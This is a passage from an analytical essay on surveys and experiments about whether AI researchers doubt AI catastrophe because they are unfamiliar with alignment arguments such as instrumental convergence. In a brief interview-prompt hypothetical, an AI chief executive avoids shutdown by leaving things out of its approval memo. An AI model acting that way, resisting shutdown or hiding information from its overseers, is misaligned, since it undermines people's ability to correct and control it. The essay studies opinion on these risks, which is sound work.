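Percentages for the Russell questions have not been published for every wave, but Grace and colleagues describe how the answers changed between 2016 and 2023. A related measure, the share of respondents who want society to give AI safety research more priority, has a figure for all four waves. In the table below, a dash means that the figure is in neither the papers on the earlier waves nor the press coverage of the 2024 wave.

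| Wave | Respondents | Russell's problem | Want more safety research | Median for "extremely bad" | General extinction question, median and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Rated less important, less valuable to work on and easier than in later waves | 49% | 5% | — |
| 2022 | 738 | Same pattern as in 2023 | 68% | 5% | 5%, 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 54% at least "very important"; 57% harder than other AI problems | 70% | 5% | 5%, 16.2% |
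| 2024 | 1,580 | — | 72% | — | 10%, 18.3% |

Endorsement rose most clearly between 2016 and 2022, but the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. They did become less optimistic over this period, since the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Grace and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues got a lower median for an extremely bad outcome, 2%, when they asked machine learning researchers the same question in 2019.

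This is weak evidence against a link, because estimates can change a lot while the median stays the same. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median was 5% in both years. Estimates could likewise have risen between 2016 and 2022 without changing the median.

Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a better test of the unfamiliarity explanation. AI Impacts finished the first in August 2022 and ran the second in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety, one of which called for a pause in giant AI experiments, appeared between the two. Almost every AI researcher must have heard by then that some colleagues feared extinction. If many had given low estimates in 2022 because they hadn't come across such concerns, the average should have risen in 2023.

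Researchers' estimates of catastrophe did not rise noticeably. The mean on the general question rose by half a point, while the mean on the loss-of-control question fell by about one point and the mean for "extremely bad" fell by five. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the true change in its mean could be as much as a four-point rise or a three-point fall. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the large increase that the strong claim would predict. The claim could still be true if researchers read headlines rather than arguments, which is quite plausible for many of them, or if they learned the arguments but also saw something reassuring in the new systems.

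The 2024 rise is harder to interpret. If the Russell answers also went up that year, the two would have risen together, but other beliefs changed too. Respondents' forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060 in the 2022 wave, by 2047 in the 2023 wave and by 2042 in the 2024 wave. A researcher who expects such machines sooner might raise her estimate without changing her mind about alignment at all. (The forecast moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 with almost no effect on the general question, so shorter timelines are not a very satisfying explanation either.)

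The two trends could match perfectly even if researchers who endorse Russell's argument gave the same estimates, on average, as those who don't. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers endorse it in one wave, and that the average estimate is 10% both among them and among the rest. A startling new AI system then appears, and in the next wave 60 of 100 endorse the argument and the average estimate is 14% in both groups.

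A real link between endorsing the argument and giving higher risk estimates can also fail to show up in the trend. If researchers who endorse the argument estimate the risk at 20% on average and the rest at 10%, an increase in endorsement from 40 to 60 researchers out of 100 should raise the overall mean from 14% to 16%. But if reassuring news lowers everyone's estimate by two percentage points over the same period, the mean stays at 14%.

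### What the individual answers could show

The direct way to measure the link is to compare the estimates of respondents who gave different answers about Russell's problem. No published analysis seems to do this. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues compare estimates by region, workplace and how much respondents had thought about the subject, but not by answers to the Russell questions.

The anonymised data are public, so anyone can make the comparison. The random assignment of questions reduces the sample but is only a minor obstacle, because nearly everyone who answered the Russell questions in 2023 should also have given two catastrophe estimates. Everyone got the five-outcome question, and almost everyone who finished the survey got one of the three direct questions.

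If the Russell questions went to half of the sample, or about 1,300 people, a correlation would need to be only about 0.05 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.19 in Field's survey. Analysts could also check whether the link holds among people who had thought about AI's impacts to a similar extent, and whether estimates correlate with answers about the problem's importance, its difficulty or the value of working on it now.

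The Russell questions do not separate the alignment problem from instrumental convergence, but another part of the 2023 survey nearly does. AI Impacts asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. One trait was that they "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", which is how systems with badly chosen objectives tend to cause trouble, and 82% thought it likely or very likely. Another was that they "take actions to attain power", which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and this was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

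So researchers were much more likely to expect surprising behaviour than power-seeking. If their answers about power-seeking predict their catastrophe estimates and their answers about unexpected methods do not, instrumental convergence is probably the idea that separates researchers who worry about catastrophe from those who don't. All of these respondents should also have answered the five-outcome question, so a correlation as small as 0.08 would be detectable for either trait. The wording is a slight problem because a respondent could expect "at least some" systems to seek power because a person told them to, without accepting instrumental convergence.

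If AI Impacts showed Russell's passage to a random half of respondents, and did so before asking about extinction, the other half would be a control group for the passage's effect on their estimates. With 1,300 people in each group, a difference of about two percentage points between the average estimates would be statistically significant. This would measure only the effect of reading one paragraph, which is much less than the literature that Field thinks sceptics have missed.

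### Researchers who had thought more about advanced AI

The closest published test compares respondents by how much they said they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the 2023 extinction questions, those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median estimate of 9%. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median of 5%, which was also the whole sample's median on the general extinction question.

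The direction of the difference fits the unfamiliarity explanation. But few people answer 9%, so a median of 9% suggests that the group divided almost evenly between answers below 10% and answers of 10% or more. In the whole sample, about 47% gave at least 10%. People who had thought a lot made up about 40% of the sample, so if about 50% of them gave at least 10%, about 44% of everyone else did. The gap between the medians therefore probably reflects a difference of about six percentage points in how many people gave at least 10%.

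The preprint also contains a much more dramatic comparison, from the five-outcome question.

| | Thought little or very little (621 people) | Thought a lot or a great deal (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

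The rows contradict each other. A group's median probability for an extremely bad outcome cannot be 5% if 71% of the group gave it more than 10%, and its median for an extremely good outcome cannot be 15% if only 41% gave that more than 10%. If the second row were right, people who had thought a lot would be twice as likely to give a high estimate.

The results for the whole sample show which rows to believe. About 38% of the 2,704 respondents, or roughly 1,030 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the 34% and 71% were both correct, the two groups they describe would account for about 1,000 of those people. Fewer than 30 of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount, or about 3%, would then have given that answer. It would be very strange for that group to be so much less worried than both those who had thought less and those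 who had thought more.

Most likely, someone swapped the 41% and the 71%. If so, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a high probability, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The figure for the remaining respondents would then be about 37%, which is between the two. The seven-point gap is also close to the six points estimated from the extinction questions, which further supports the correction. The threshold must also have been "10% or more" rather than "more than 10%", because otherwise the 68% would not fit with a median of 10%.

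The correction greatly weakens the unfamiliarity explanation. Among people who had thought little, 66% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If thinking more would have made them answer like the people who had thought a lot, the printed figures imply that this share would fall to 29%, so a lack of thought would account for more than half of their doubt. With the corrected figures, the share would fall only to 59%, and a lack of thought would account for about a tenth of their doubt.

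The seven-point gap is probably not due to chance, since a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. Self-reports of past thinking are rather unreliable, so the true gap may be larger, but even a gap twice as large would account for only about a fifth of the doubt in this group. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may also think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned, which could explain some of the gap.

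In the corrected figures, people who had thought more about advanced AI also gave a higher median probability of an extremely good outcome, at 15% compared with 10%. Thinking about advanced AI seems to go with expecting extreme effects, whether good or bad, which would make sense if these people take the prospect of very powerful systems more seriously.

Respondents' answers differed about as much by where they had studied as by how much thought they had given the subject. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. Neither gap is good evidence that place of study or amount of thought is the main cause of doubt about catastrophe.

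Respondents may also have thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines without knowing the arguments for catastrophe. Those impacts include unemployment, surveillance and propaganda, and 86% of respondents in 2023 thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A researcher who has worried about deepfakes for years could truthfully say that she had thought a great deal about AI's impacts without having read about instrumental convergence.

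## What happens when researchers are given the arguments

Nobody seems to have run the best test of whether learning the arguments makes AI researchers more worried. In that test, experimenters would teach the arguments to a random half of several hundred researchers, and ask all of them to estimate the probability of catastrophe beforehand, soon afterwards and a year later. Vael Gates presented the arguments to ordinary AI researchers, but had no control group and didn't ask for a probability. Field had a control group but too few participants. The experimenters who did ask for a probability mostly asked people who don't work on AI.

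### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Almost two in five of the 97 were PhD students. The group is probably closer to typical AI researchers than Field's respondents are, although people who found the subject silly may have declined to be interviewed.

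Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates explained the alignment problem by asking the researcher to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Nobody yet knows how to express these wishes mathematically. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

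Gates called instrumental convergence "instrumental incentives" and illustrated it with the AI chief executive, which notices that its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down. It has no survival instinct, but it now has a reason to leave things out of its one-page memo asking for approval. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or restricted, and that this is dangerous.

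| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called the argument invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Must have done both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

Gates's team counted researchers as accepting an argument if they called it valid at least once. By that standard, a majority accepted each argument. But at most 37 of the 95 (39%) accepted the alignment argument without rejecting it at some point, and at most 40 of the 91 (44%) did so for the instrumental argument. Many researchers were presumably working out what they thought as they talked. The counts are also rough, because one person did most of the labelling and nobody checked all of it.

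Both arguments also make two claims at once, so a researcher might accept one claim and still reject the argument. For example, she might agree that an AI will have some reason to avoid being switched off but not think this is dangerous.

Among these researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the roughly 57 who had not heard of alignment, 30 (about 53%) accepted the alignment argument, compared with roughly 64% of those who had. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.

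Of all the figures, the 53% is the closest to a test of whether most doubters would change their minds on hearing the arguments, as the strong claim requires. About half of the newcomers accepted this argument, and some of them would probably have agreed with it beforehand. The other half didn't accept it, even though they heard it from someone who could answer their questions and correct misunderstandings.

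Accepting the alignment argument correlated slightly more strongly with thinking that AGI will happen (0.28) than with having heard of AI safety (0.19), though a difference that small could easily be chance in a sample this size. Most people who accepted the argument expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the argument. Expecting AGI therefore looks more like a precondition for accepting the argument than a sufficient reason to accept it.

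Some researchers also seem to have changed their minds about AGI as they talked. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates's team checked four of the nine and found that they gave the estimate after they said it would never happen. Talking about AGI may therefore raise some people's catastrophe estimates by making AGI seem more plausible, even if it doesn't persuade them of anything about alignment.

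The researchers' objections look more like disagreement than ignorance. Some objected to the alignment argument because they expected developers to solve such problems in their normal work or catch them in testing. Others said that perfect alignment isn't necessary, or that humans have alignment problems too, which puts some limit on how much worse an AI could be. The most common replies to the instrumental argument were that designers would choose an objective that doesn't create these incentives, and that humans or other AIs would supervise the system. Seventeen people thought misuse was the bigger problem.

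Most of these replies are about Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and his fifth, that correction fails. Writers on AI safety have answers to most of these replies, so more reading might still change some minds. But a researcher who says that testing will catch the problem has understood the argument well enough to reject a specific premise. It would be odd to call her uninformed because she hasn't read the rebuttal, since by that standard Gates would be uninformed for not having read her reply to it.

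Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got replies from 82. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new actions in their work. These figures are high for a single conversation, and because nearly everyone replied, they can't be explained by only enthusiasts answering.

Gates didn't ask which way the beliefs had moved, though. About 60% of the researchers who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. That gap could be due to chance, but it makes it risky to read "lasting effect" as "became more worried". Some of the doubters may have accepted the argument later, while others may have left with a clearer idea of why they disagreed.

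The answers about new actions fit the learning explanation better. Almost all of the 12 people who took new actions had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had been holding some researchers back. However, none of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, though Gates didn't ask everyone about it. The question about new actions was also yes-or-no, so we don't know what they did.

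### Field's reading experiment

Field built his survey on Gates's interviews. He took 42 of them, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and reworded the nine most common as the statements his respondents rated. Those ratings served as the "before" measurement in an experiment. Field then had each respondent read one short text, which took less than five minutes, and rate the same nine statements again. The survey software chose the text at random from four:

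- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the essay that AI Impacts quotes in its questions about the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about technology that is mostly about things other than AI
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control.

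Respondents who finished the reading became slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about them. Field found that neither change was statistically significant. The emotional scenario produced much the same response as the *WIRED* article, and respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four.

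The experiment was too small to show whether the learning explanation is wrong, although this result looks like evidence against it. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each of the four texts. Only Russell's text was chosen as a summary of the alignment argument, so the natural comparison is between the roughly 22 people who read it and the roughly 22 who read *WIRED*.

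Before the reading, ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. If each person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, which is fairly generous for a single question, then the standard deviation of the *changes* is

$$1.19\times\sqrt{2(1-0.8)}\approx 0.75$$

and the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average changes is

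$$0.75\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{22}+\frac{1}{22}}\approx 0.23$$

An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 0.64 points, to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on this statement, so five minutes of Russell's arguments would have had to close more than a third of that gap for Field to have a good chance of detecting an effect.

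More plausibly, one reader in four would move one step down the scale, an average shift of 0.25 points. That would be impressive for a short excerpt, but an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four times in five.

Field found a correlation of -0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated. If familiarity caused all of this correlation, a respondent who went from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above would lower her rating by about 2 × 0.23 × 1.19 ≈ 0.55 points. The experiment would miss even an effect of this size about a third of the time, and nobody learns that much in five minutes. The null result is therefore compatible with the learning explanation being entirely correct, and counts only against the idea that a short text can transform researchers' views.

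Another problem is that 24 people left before finishing. If the texts irritated sceptics enough to make them quit, those who stayed would be more receptive than researchers in general. The written comments on the readings show some irritation. One respondent complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and another said there was no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Understanding instrumental convergence wouldn't answer the first complaint, which is about how fast AI will progress.

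Field suggests that his respondents barely changed their views because they hold coherent worldviews and may become defensive when challenged. This fits badly with his conclusion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity, because introducing researchers to the arguments shouldn't help much if arguments rarely change their worldviews. Both could be true if what researchers read early in their careers shapes their outlook and they resist change later, but then teaching the concepts to established sceptics would come too late.

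### The Harvard event

The Harvard book talk produced a clear increase in estimates, though among a very different group of people. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and only eight of the 89 who completed both surveys were faculty or academic researchers in any field.

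Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. The earlier figure was already about three times the AI researchers' mean on a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume largely unimpeded development. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The ranges were up to 20 percentage points wide, so some of the 54 may have changed their estimate a little without leaving their range.

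| Had previously heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Newcomers raised their estimates the most, as would be expected if unfamiliarity holds estimates down. If the talk had only made people feel they ought to give a higher number, the increase might have been similar at every level of familiarity. Kestin and Soares also found that people's starting estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimate, so the increase probably didn't come only from those who were already worried. But few attendees were firm sceptics at the start, so these results are weak evidence of how a researcher who starts at 1% would respond.

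The learning explanation fits the final estimates less well. People at every level of familiarity had started with similar estimates, but afterwards those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more, with a correlation of -0.25. If estimates rose because people learned the arguments, newcomers should have started below the experts and caught up with them. An hour with a persuasive speaker may raise people's estimates more than long study does, perhaps because someone who has studied the subject has also heard more replies.

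There was no control group, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in the room with a speaker who had just argued that everyone might die. Kestin and Soares note that social pressure could have raised the answers, though the polling was anonymous. One of the two people reporting the results was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. Attendees answered immediately afterwards, so it is unknown whether the 6-point increase lasted even a day.

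### Tests on the public

AI Impacts' post *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows that a control text would have been useful at Harvard. It describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read a short argument, and then estimated it again.

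There were ten real arguments and a control. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls the one closest to the alignment problem "competent non-aligned agents". According to this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them capable enough to gain power, so that AIs end up controlling the future. The control was also introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI could contribute a lot to music production.

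In the main round, 20% of respondents raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Among those who read a real argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 people, an imbalance of 20% to 15% would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is a little uncertain.

The control did better than two of the real arguments at raising estimates. Respondents also rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, which is hard to explain if they were judging whether it gave them a reason to expect extinction. Much of the change in estimates probably came from people giving slightly different answers the second time, and much of the praise was probably politeness or inattention.

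The argument about non-aligned agents ranked near the middle. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as change happening too fast. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could change considerably if AI Impacts repeated the poll.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the post offers a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, but respondents had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so those who took the experts seriously had a reason to lower their estimates. A good argument for worrying can therefore lower a reader's estimate, depending on where that estimate started.

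The first round is more relevant to what researchers might learn from reading. In that round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left theirs unchanged. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

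This result suggests that a person's level of worry depends partly on which parts of the safety literature they read. Someone who reads only the case for catastrophe might become more worried, while someone who reads the objections as well might become less worried. Thorstad's well-informed doubt would then be less of an exception. AI Impacts didn't give respondents replies to the counterarguments, so the poll doesn't show whether a longer exchange would push estimates back up.

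These results may not hold for researchers. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and says it did not check carefully for errors. Members of the public may also follow the arguments less well than researchers do. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a larger test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them and jobs and children were the most likely. This is compatible with an increase in estimates, since someone can come to think extinction more likely and still care more about her job next year. The result suggests that campaigners and persuasion researchers should measure beliefs and willingness to act separately.

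### Months of discussion

None of these people spent more than about an hour with the arguments in the tests. A researcher who knows instrumental convergence well has usually had months or years to read about it, discuss it with colleagues and notice examples in her own work. The learning explanation could still be right about this slower kind of learning even if reading a five-minute text has no effect.

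The best evidence on longer exposure comes from forecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) spent four months discussing threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

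The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers had run the tournament, followed it up in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all specialists in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about 170.

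Unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor explanation for these sceptics' doubt, since they were working with people who took the arguments seriously and wanted to explain them. Of the tests described here, these two are the hardest to reconcile with the strong claim, because they come closest to presenting the case properly to doubters.

They still fall well short of refuting it. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with extreme views are probably harder to persuade than a researcher who says 5% but hasn't thought much about the matter. Superforecasters may also approach the question differently from AI researchers, for example by giving more weight to how rarely predictions of doom have come true. The specialists didn't change their minds much either after hearing the sceptics' best arguments, so if this resistance shows that the sceptics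 weren't merely uninformed, it shows the same about the specialists.

People who take part in adversarial collaborations do sometimes change their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Several of the last group thought that both theories had become more precise. Those researchers could test their disagreements by running an experiment together, which is not possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

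Four months of discussion is also less than years of study, for which there is only observational evidence because nobody can randomly assign AI researchers to spend five years on AI safety. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about advanced AI gave somewhat higher estimates, but they had chosen to think about it.

An experiment of intermediate length could use AI safety courses and fellowships, many of which presumably turn away qualified applicants. An organiser could draw lots for the last places, then ask everyone in the draw for a catastrophe estimate a year later. The difference between those who got in and those who didn't would show the effect of several weeks of study, but only on people who wanted to study the subject, whereas the strong claim is about researchers who don't.

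An experimenter would probably have to pay those researchers to read the arguments. If answers varied as much as those to AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023, the experimenter would need about 330 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the average estimate. Roughly half as many would be enough if the researchers also gave estimates beforehand and these had a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones. Recruiting a few hundred researchers for a longer and better-paid task seems feasible, since AI Impacts got thousands to answer its 2023 survey for $50 each.

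## Profession, self-selection and shared outlook

The correlations in Field's survey could exist even if learning about instrumental convergence had never changed anyone's mind. Worried people may go into safety work and pick up its vocabulary there.

A researcher's general view of AI could have the same effect without anyone changing jobs. A researcher who thinks of AI as a kind of software will probably expect it to fail as software does, so she has little reason to expect extinction or to read about agents that resist being switched off. A colleague who thinks of advanced AI as more like a new species has a reason to do both.

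### Seven safety researchers

Field gives average ratings for safety researchers, academics and people in industry. All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one seventh (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so they almost certainly come from seven people. The same check on the other two groups suggests 55 academics and 14 people in industry.

Field labels his chart of respondents' careers as covering all 111 people, but its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111. They fit a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. About 25 respondents therefore seem not to have stated a career, and one of the eight safety researchers seems not to have rated the statements.

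| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
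| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Some of these gaps are too large to attribute to chance, even with only seven safety researchers. The difference between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated is about 3.6 standard errors. On the off-switch statement, the seven safety researchers' ratings add up to nine, so at least five of them strongly disagreed and none agreed.

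With only seven safety researchers, however, a single answer can noticeably change the average. If one of them had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have been 2.14 rather than 1.57. The seven are also not a random sample, since Field recruited most of them through his own fellowship programme, ERA.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence also seems to depend more on whether people worked in safety than on whether they were academics. Field reports that 70% of academics were unfamiliar with the term, compared with 63% of all respondents. If both figures cover the 86 people who stated a career, about 14 of the 29 non-academics were unfamiliar with it. Eight of the 29 were safety researchers, who presumably knew the term, so about two-thirds of the other 21 did not, nearly the same share as among academics.

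### How much profession could explain

A rough calculation illustrates how much a few safety researchers can matter. It is not one of Field's results, and one input is an assumption because he charts familiarity by profession without giving the numbers.

The correlation between belonging to a group and giving a high rating is

$$r=\frac{\text{group's average}-\text{everyone else's average}}{\text{standard deviation of all ratings}}\times\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

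where *p* is the group's share of the sample. Field's averages fit a total of 83 people who rated the statements, so *p* is 7/83. On whether the risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, the other 76 people averaged about 3.28 and the standard deviation was 1.19. The correlation between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated is therefore

$$\frac{1.57-3.28}{1.19}\times\sqrt{\frac{7}{83}\times\frac{76}{83}}\approx -0.40$$

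If safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3 points, the same formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between being a safety researcher and familiarity with the term. The published percentages imply roughly that standard deviation.

If familiarity and belief were unrelated among people in the same profession, their overall correlation would be the product of these two figures, −0.40 × 0.43 ≈ −0.17. Field found −0.23. The correlation left after controlling for profession is

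$$\frac{-0.23-(-0.17)}{\sqrt{(1-0.40^2)(1-0.43^2)}}\approx -0.07$$

With 83 people, the 95% interval around this figure would run from about −0.28 to 0.15. Seven people could thus account for about three-quarters of the correlation Field highlights.

Profession explains less of the other correlations with instrumental convergence, under the same assumption:

| Belief | Correlation with being a safety researcher | Expected from profession alone | Observed by Field | Left after controlling for profession |
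|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | -0.40 | -0.17 | -0.23 | -0.07 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs | -0.34 | -0.14 | -0.30 | -0.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools | -0.14 | -0.06 | -0.19 | -0.15 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

None of the figures in the last column would be statistically significant with 83 people, but the pattern makes some sense. Instrumental convergence is an argument about goals, self-preservation and the off switch, so learning it could affect people's beliefs about those topics more than their overall view of the risk of catastrophe. If so, people outside safety work who know the idea may be a little more doubtful about the off switch but hardly more worried about catastrophe.

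The results depend on the assumed gap in familiarity. If the gap were only one point, the remaining correlation for "overstated" would be about −0.16, and if it were 2.5 points, about −0.02. Field's raw data on each respondent's profession, familiarity with instrumental convergence and rating of the statement would make this assumption unnecessary. With those data, one could also exclude the safety researchers and recalculate the −0.23 correlation.

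The concepts could have a noticeable effect even if the figure of −0.07 is accurate. Some safety researchers presumably read Bostrom, found him convincing and changed careers. Their reading caused their worry, but the calculation attributes it to their profession. Controlling for profession therefore understates the effect of learning the concepts if the arguments draw people into safety research. The raw correlation overstates that effect if people join because they are already worried and learn the terms afterwards.

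The figure among people outside safety work is still more useful for assessing the strong claim about unfamiliarity. That claim is about why ordinary AI researchers doubt catastrophe, and most safety researchers do not have those doubts.

### Tools and agents

Field thinks his respondents' beliefs form two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people compare AI to other software, think it can be turned off, consider the risks overstated and want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people compare future AIs to a species, expect them to develop drives for self-preservation and want more caution. People in the second cluster also know more safety terms and are more likely to be safety researchers.

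The differences are sometimes large. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off our AIs, while those who wanted people never to build AGI gave it 1.8.

Field identified the clusters from a diagram in which he linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He included the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the clusters look tidier than his respondents' views as a whole. Correlated beliefs also don't imply two kinds of people, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't imply that people are either tall and heavy or short and light.

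At least 20% of respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them.

The correlations between beliefs are some evidence against unfamiliarity as the main source of the tool outlook. If not knowing about instrumental convergence were the only reason the beliefs went together, the correlation between "overstated" and "we can always turn them off" should be about −0.23 × −0.30 ≈ 0.07. Field describes the beliefs in this cluster as strongly correlated, and his diagram shows only correlations of at least 0.25. Noisy answers can't account for the difference. If only 60% of the variation in each answer were stable, correcting for the noise would raise the 0.07 to about 0.19, but it would also raise the 0.25 to about 0.42. Something other than familiarity with this term must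 explain most of the correlation within the cluster.

The correlations can't show why respondents' views on alignment concepts and catastrophe are related. A respondent might conclude that the risks are overstated because people could turn a dangerous AI off. Or she might find the idea of catastrophe ridiculous and reject any statement that seems to support it. Both answers might also come from years of working with systems that do nothing until someone runs them.

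A shared outlook wouldn't have to be very powerful to produce Field's main result. If it correlated at 0.6 with calling the risks overstated and at −0.4 with knowing about instrumental convergence, those two would correlate at −0.24 even if reading about the concept had no effect.

One candidate is a person's attitude to thought experiments. Field compares his clusters to machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced ones. People who use the philosophical approach take examples like Bostrom's sand-counting AI seriously. Someone who distrusts such examples will find the literature on instrumental convergence rather pointless and will also see less reason to worry, even if she knows exactly what the argument is.

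If safety researchers differed from academics only in having learned the safety arguments, the two groups should answer the question about AI welfare similarly, because instrumental convergence gives no reason to think that an AI's wellbeing matters. Field writes that support was similar across groups, but his table shows safety researchers a full point above academics. The gap was only 0.36 on self-preservation drives, where instrumental convergence is directly relevant. With seven safety researchers, the difference on welfare is barely significant, at about 2.1 standard errors. Still, it suggests that safety researchers share a broader set of views, perhaps because they expect very capable AI sooner or because they spend time with the same people.

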